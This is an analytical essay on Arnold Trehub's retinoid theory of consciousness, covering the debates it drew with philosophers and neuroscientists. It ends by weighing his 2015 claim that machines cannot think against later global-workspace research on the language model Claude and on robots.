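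In 1983 the psychologist Irvin Rock had proposed instead that the visual system underestimates the figure's speed, and that an "executive agency" in the brain uses that mistaken speed to work out where the hidden parts should be. Trehub and Pollatsek objected that this agency was an unexplained little man in the head. To test the two theories against each other, they replaced the slit with a triangular window, 30 millimetres high and 15 wide, and slid a circle with a vertical line through it back and forth behind the window about twice a second. They argued that on Rock's theory the circle should just look narrower. The retinoid, however, should shift the pattern fastest at the wide base of the window, where more cells receive direct stimulation, and slowest near the tip. This should make the circle look egg-shaped and swing like a pendulum, and they reported that it does.

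This is the most impressive result in the paper, because the model predicted an illusion that nobody had described. But it is weaker evidence against Rock's theory than they thought. The visible parts of the figure travel further at the base of the window than near its tip, so some of the swing may already be in what reaches the eye. A version of Rock's theory in which the brain estimates speed separately at each height might also explain the illusion.

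### Hankins on location, the observer and awareness

Trehub cited the SMTT experiment against the philosopher Colin McGinn, who holds that consciousness is non-spatial. Hankins was willing to accept that the experiment proved the brain builds spatial models and that these contribute to experience, but he denied that it showed consciousness to be spatial modelling.

Hankins argued that much of what people think about has no location. He gave the number 2 and economic inflation as examples, and said that his own thoughts about inflation were nowhere in space. Trehub replied that he was locating the experience, not the thing it was about. A griffin has no place in the physical world, but when he pictured one, the image seemed to be somewhere behind his eyes. Distant thunder came from some direction, even if a vague one, and inner speech seemed to be in his head. Thomson agreed with Trehub about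 the number 2. The number is not in space, he said, but thinking about it felt as though it happened around his head.

A commenter named Kar offered a harder case. Someone with an appointment at five glances at the clock, sees that it is 4:48 and immediately knows, without words or a picture, that he will be late. Trehub answered that the brain draws this conclusion unconsciously. The person might feel in his body that something is wrong, but he becomes conscious that it concerns being late only when words or images enter retinoid space. This answer somewhat weakens the evidence for the theory, because if Trehub counts every thought that seems to have no location as unconscious, no report of such a thought can count against him.

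Hankins also suspected that the theory needed a hidden observer inside the head to look at the model. The philosopher Marcin Milkowski made the same objection on The Brains Blog, arguing that anyone watching the theatre would need a theatre of his own, and so on without end. Trehub replied that the self is the point from which the space extends, not an observer of it. He said that the synaptic matrices, which are unconscious and act as the theatre's audience, detect and classify what appears in the space. This avoids the regress, because a matrix can recognise a pattern by adding up synaptic strengths. Milkowski thought that this reply left almost nothing of the theatre and turned the theory into a respectable but ordinary account of information processing.

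The question of awareness is more pressing without an observer. Hankins wrote that containing a model of something is not the same as being aware of it. Trehub offered no further mechanism, because in his view retinoid activity is the awareness. When Tom asked why it should be, Trehub replied that every science has such gaps, and that physicists do not understand why an electric current produces a magnetic field. But physicists can measure the current and the field separately and state exactly how one depends on the other. Nobody has yet measured activity in a retinoid, so there is no corresponding law relating it to awareness.

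### Carruthers on sensory content

In a post on The Brains Blog, the philosopher Peter Carruthers asked why people use images and inner speech to think consciously about abstract matters, such as God or the validity of an argument. He answered that mammals and birds inherited an attention system that selects sensory information and broadcasts it to the rest of the brain, and that humans had to use this system for abstract thinking.

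Trehub objected that one part of conscious thought, our sense of the space we are in, is not sensory. Carruthers said that this misread him. He accepted that experience has a good deal of innate structure and that some concepts are innate, but argued that such content can become conscious only if it is bound to something sensory, either perceived or imagined. Trehub then cited the SMTT triangle, which people see although no whole triangle reaches their eyes. Carruthers replied that what they see is still a visual representation, and suggested "sensory-involving" as a better term for what he meant.

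The example failed against Carruthers, since a triangle the brain has assembled from slices is as visual as any other. Trehub fell back on his main claim that the self-centred space has to exist before any sensory content can appear in it, so consciousness comes first. A reader named Charles compared this to calling a blank canvas a picture of a scene, and thought the dispute was largely about words. Trehub answered that the empty space already has left and right, near and far.

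The disagreement is more than verbal, however. Carruthers could accept that the space comes first and still hold that nobody is conscious until something sensory appears in it, whereas Trehub thought the empty space was enough for consciousness. Deciding between them would require finding a person who was conscious without perceiving or imagining anything, and Trehub did not cite such a case in the exchange.

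## Public debates, the claim about machines, and reception, 2006 to 2026

Trehub took part in most of these debates online and late in life. In 2006, the year he turned 83, Edge asked its contributors for a dangerous idea as its annual question. In *Modern science is a product of biology*, Trehub (2006) replied that human biology generates even relativity, quantum theory and the theory of evolution, and that the particular capacities of that biology necessarily limit these theories. He concluded that the scope of scientific knowledge is therefore "not open-ended".

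Trehub's starting point is hard to dispute for anyone who thinks that brains do the thinking, but it does not prove that science has to stop somewhere. A limited mechanism can produce unlimited results, as when someone who has learned to add one to any number can always produce a new one. To support his conclusion, Trehub would have needed to show that some facts lie beyond anything a human brain could represent, even with instruments and notation, and his three-sentence answer did not attempt this.

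### The 2009 workshop

Trehub's most organised debate took place on a website run by the journal Nature, where researchers could set up discussion groups. Alfredo Pereira, who later co-edited the 2013 Cambridge book, ran a public group on the brain and consciousness with about a thousand members. The group led to a private workshop for invited theorists. Pereira recalls in *Notes on the Guidelines of the 2009 Online Workshop* (2022) that the sociologist Hans Ricke presided and that he himself coordinated the workshop with Trehub. The 22 contributors included Bernard Baars, who first proposed the global workspace theory, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Anil Seth, and the philosopher Ned Block.

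According to the abstract on PhilPeople, fifteen of them presented a theory, and the group spent a week on each. The discussion lasted more than half a year and filled nearly 1,000 pages. *Understanding consciousness* (Pereira, Edwards and colleagues, 2010) summarizes the main outcomes in seven pages of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Trehub was one of its six authors. The participants never reached a final consensus. A smaller group continued in another forum and produced the Cambridge book.

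Pereira credited Trehub with a clear and scientifically workable answer to the question of who the conscious subject is. But he denied that mapping things in space is the fundamental feature of consciousness, because he thought this account left out pain, thirst, fear and pleasure. A map can show which tooth a pain is in without showing what makes it hurt. He added that living individuals, unlike maps, have feelings. Ricke agreed, and doubted that the retinoid system could accommodate a concept such as the Holocaust.

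This objection is harder to answer than Hankins's complaint that some thoughts have no location, because it concerns the other features of experiences that do have one. On Conscious Entities, Trehub placed feelings vaguely within the outline of the body in retinoid space. That locates a toothache but does not explain its unpleasantness. Pereira suggested a compromise in which other brain circuits produce the quality of a feeling and the retinoid perhaps supplies its location. Trehub could not have accepted this without giving up his claim that retinoid activity is enough for consciousness, because the retinoid would then be only one component of it. Pereira's notes concentrate on the exchanges that shaped his own later work, so they are a better record of the criticism than of Trehub's side.

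The quality of discussion in the open forums varied more. In the PhilPapers thread *The 'Explanatory Gap'*, a reader of the retinoid paper connected its patients, who ignored the left side of an imagined square, with a local pharmacy that put cosmetics on the left because shoppers tend to turn that way. The patients had brain damage, so shopping habits have no bearing on them. The thread on Conscious Entities had more than eighty comments and was far more searching. Trehub answered patiently throughout, and he said the most there about global workspaces and machines.

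### A workspace without a point of view

Trehub had first discussed the global workspace theory in a reply to Dehaene's talk to an Edge audience in Paris. In *Signatures of Consciousness*, Dehaene (2009) described experiments with words that people sometimes see and sometimes miss. People can read a word that flashes on a screen for about 30 milliseconds, but if a string of other letters follows in the same place within about 50 milliseconds, they see only the string. At one delay they see the word about half the time, so an experimenter can compare brain recordings in which the display is the same and only the person's awareness differs.

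Dehaene reported that recordings from the two kinds of trial can be identical for roughly the first 270 milliseconds. The brain may even work out the meaning of a word that the person never sees. After that, the recordings diverge sharply. When the person sees the word, a large wave called the P3 appears in the EEG, and distant regions of the brain begin to oscillate in step. Dehaene took this to be the moment when the word enters the workspace and becomes available to many other processes at once.

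Trehub praised the work but objected that it measured changes in "a person who is already conscious". Someone who misses the word still sees the screen and the letters that replaced it. Comparing the two kinds of trial can therefore show what makes a particular item conscious, but not what makes the person conscious. He accepted that a global workspace is a key function of consciousness, but thought that explaining consciousness required showing how the brain represents a surrounding world from the person's own perspective. Dehaene had said at the start of his talk that he would leave aside the sense of being "I or Me", so the two men disagreed less about the data than about whether that question could be postponed.

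The objection holds for the word experiments but not for the whole talk, because Dehaene also described a test for patients who cannot communicate. The patient repeatedly hears four identical tones followed by a different one, until a listener would expect the last tone to differ. Occasionally all five tones are the same, which should surprise only a patient whose brain has picked up the pattern of the whole series. The surprise shows up as a P3. Dehaene's colleagues found no such response in coma patients or in most patients in a vegetative state, but they found it in most minimally conscious patients and in every fully conscious person they tested. These results tie the workspace to being conscious at all, as well as to seeing a particular word.

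It still leaves open why the link exists. In *Reply to Stanislas Dehaene*, Harris (2009) asked why neurons firing in one pattern should be conscious when neurons firing in another are not. The question applies equally to Trehub, who defined retinoid activity as conscious.

On Conscious Entities, Trehub wrote that a Google server centre is "a vast global workspace", but that nobody would consider it conscious, because it has no point of origin within a surrounding space. He put the theory as an equation: consciousness is a global workspace with subjectivity.

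The example counts against the view that sharing information widely is enough for consciousness. But Dehaene's theory also requires a workspace with a very small capacity, where an item that gets in keeps others out, whereas a server centre handles enormous numbers of requests at once. To make the point against Dehaene, Trehub needed a system with this kind of workspace but no point of view, and he had no such example.

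### The 2015 argument about machines

Edge's question for 2015 was "What do you think about machines that think?" Trehub (2015), in *Machines (Humanly Constructed Artifacts) Cannot Think*, again needed only three sentences. Set out step by step, the argument is:

1. Thinking requires a point of view, meaning a unique perspective on the things in the world to which one's internal symbols refer.
2. No machine has a point of view.
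3. Machines therefore cannot think.

To support the second step, Trehub observed that people provide the referents themselves when they look at a machine's output. When a forecasting program prints "rain", for instance, the forecaster connects the word with wet streets. In his last sentence, Trehub wrote more warmly that such machines had been "an extremely important adjunct to human thought".

The second premise covers only existing machines, so it can support at most the claim that no machine does think, not that no machine can. The observation about output is also weaker than it looks, because people supply referents for one another's words too. A listener has to work out which dog a stranger is talking about, but this doesn't mean the stranger had no dog in mind.

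Other contributors were divided on the question. In *I Think That Machines Can't Think*, Derman (2015) came close to Trehub's position, arguing that a machine gets its quality from the point of view of a mind. The physicist Sean Carroll took the opposite view in *We Are All Machines That Think*, a post on his blog, Preposterous Universe. He argued that people are machines that evolved, and that the distinction between evolved and built machines is fading. Trehub's title avoids the conflict with Carroll's wording by limiting "machines" to things that people construct, but it leaves open why it should matter how a mechanism came about.

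That question is especially awkward for Trehub because he held that a point of view comes from a particular arrangement of neurons, which somebody might be able to build. A few years earlier, a commenter called Vicente had asked him on Conscious Entities whether hardware and software that replicated the retinoid system would be conscious.

Trehub answered, "I don't know," and said it depended on what "replicates" meant. If the copy included the internal properties of living neurons and their local electromagnetic fields, he would guess that it was conscious. He said he knew of no artefact with a representation of three-dimensional space and a fixed point of origin, and asked whether Vicente knew of one. Tom, who had brought up Metzinger's "oceanic" experiences, suggested a robot Metzinger had described, which gradually learned the structure of its own body from its movements. Trehub knew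 of the robot but said it lacked the perspective of being at the centre of a surrounding world.

Vicente thought this was inconsistent, because if the layout of the circuit produces consciousness, it should not matter whether the parts are protein or silicon. Trehub replied that a layout is only a formal description, and that the circuit diagram of a radio cannot play music. This is true of diagrams, but Vicente was asking about a working machine. In his fullest answer, given when Vicente pressed again, Trehub guessed that a silicon retinoid with exactly the same structure and dynamics would be conscious "in principle". He wondered whether a silicon neuron could ever match a biological one closely enough, and called this an empirical problem. If a silicon mechanism did as well as the retinoid model in the same kinds of tests, he wrote, "then we might believe that it is conscious".

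Trehub's unqualified "cannot" in 2015 does not fit with that guess. He may have changed his mind, or he may have meant only the machines that existed at the time, but he didn't say which in his three sentences on Edge. If the earlier guess was right, his argument shows at most that nobody had yet built a thinking machine.

Even this more modest version is hard to reconcile with his definition of subjectivity. By the time of the exchange, self-driving cars were using laser scanners to compute the distance and direction of each obstacle in three dimensions. The result is a representation of the surrounding space with the car at its origin. If such a representation is enough for a point of view, some machines had one well before 2015. Otherwise, the geometry that Trehub made central to consciousness is not enough, and something about living neurons must supply the rest. He named their biophysical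 properties and fields as candidates, but did not explain what either would contribute.

### The case for thinking machines

The strongest reply to Trehub comes from global workspace theory, which he criticised in 2009. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) hold that a person being conscious of something means that the information has entered the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less", and that a machine could therefore do the same. They were commenting on research by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, and wrote after several rounds of discussion with the team.

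In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues searched Claude for patterns of activity that dispose it to say a particular word, either immediately or later. They averaged across a thousand prompts to identify general dispositions. The model also used these patterns as intermediate steps in reasoning. When the researchers suppressed them, it could still write fluently but struggled with more complex problems.

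One experiment bears on the claim that people supply the referents. While Claude was processing a passage in Spanish, researchers replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, Claude identified the passage's language as French and gave the currency before the euro as the franc instead of the peseta. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Inside the model, the representation evidently linked the language to facts about a country before any reader saw the output.

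Dehaene and Naccache give another example, a language model trained only on chess games in written notation. Researchers found that it had developed an internal encoding of the eight-by-eight board, though nobody had shown it one. Dehaene and Naccache also quote Douglas Hofstadter's view that when words "act like" things in the world, they refer to those things. On that view, a person reading the machine's output may discover a meaning that is already there.

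Chess is a favourable case, however, because the written moves determine the position of every piece, whereas sentences about dogs leave out a great deal about them. An encoding of the board also places the pieces only relative to one another, while Trehub's first premise requires a place from which the thinker views them.

Claude is a better test of Trehub's equation than a server centre was, because it has at least some features of Dehaene's workspace and no body. It may not have enough of those features, however. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that it has the full architecture of the brain's workspace, and they take no position on subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache note that the model lacks the brain's self-sustaining loops of activity, and that the sudden, all-or-none entry of information into its workspace has not yet been fully demonstrated. A defender of the workspace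 theory who thinks that Claude isn't conscious could cite either point without invoking a self-locus.

Robots have the body that a chatbot lacks, and they are now the most direct challenge to Trehub's second premise. Anthropic found in 2026 that language models could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller trained in advance or used simple orientation tools. A robot that has to reach a table must act on the table's distance and direction, so success makes it more likely that some part of the system tracks the world from the robot's position. The controller may do much of this spatial processing, since the language models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves. Gurnee and colleagues write of a "point of view" in Claude, but they mean an attitude, not a location. After training as an assistant, Claude registers an assistant's reactions,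 such as empathy or concern about safety, while still reading a user's message. Dehaene and Naccache expect Claude's representation of itself to be very different from a person's, partly because it has no body in a specific place. The idea that people supply all the meaning in a machine's output looks much weaker than it did in 2015. Whether any machine has a point of view in Trehub's sense is still open, because success at a task doesn't show whether a robot experiences a space around it or only computes its coordinates.

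### Reception

Trehub's papers have had a modest readership. Rankless counts 275 citations of 27 papers, or about ten per paper. This is best taken as a minimum, because the count includes only citations from papers that others have cited. It may also leave out *The Cognitive Brain*.

Those who took up his work mostly adopted his idea of a self-centred space, but not his claim that activity in it is consciousness. The best-known example is Metzinger, who cited three of Trehub's works in an encyclopedia article on the self for the idea that a first-person perspective depends on "the ability to use a centered representational space". Metzinger thus gave the retinoid a narrower role than Trehub did. Trehub quoted the article in a thread on Conscious Entities. One of the first commenters in that thread wrote that the book had suggested to him how the brain could account for the perspective built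 into experience, through a system that represents "here" and "now".

The closest technical attention to Trehub's model came from A. M. Kovalev, who published "Visual Space and Trehub's Retinoids" in 2011 and a second paper, on "spheroidal retinoids", in 2012, both in *Optoelectronics, Instrumentation and Data Processing*. Trehub came across the papers later and told readers of Conscious Entities that they described his model in detailed mathematical terms. Such a description can make a model more exact, but it cannot show that the brain works that way. Trehub recommended a diagram in the second paper to anyone who wanted to see how formidably difficult it would be to build an artificial retinoid.
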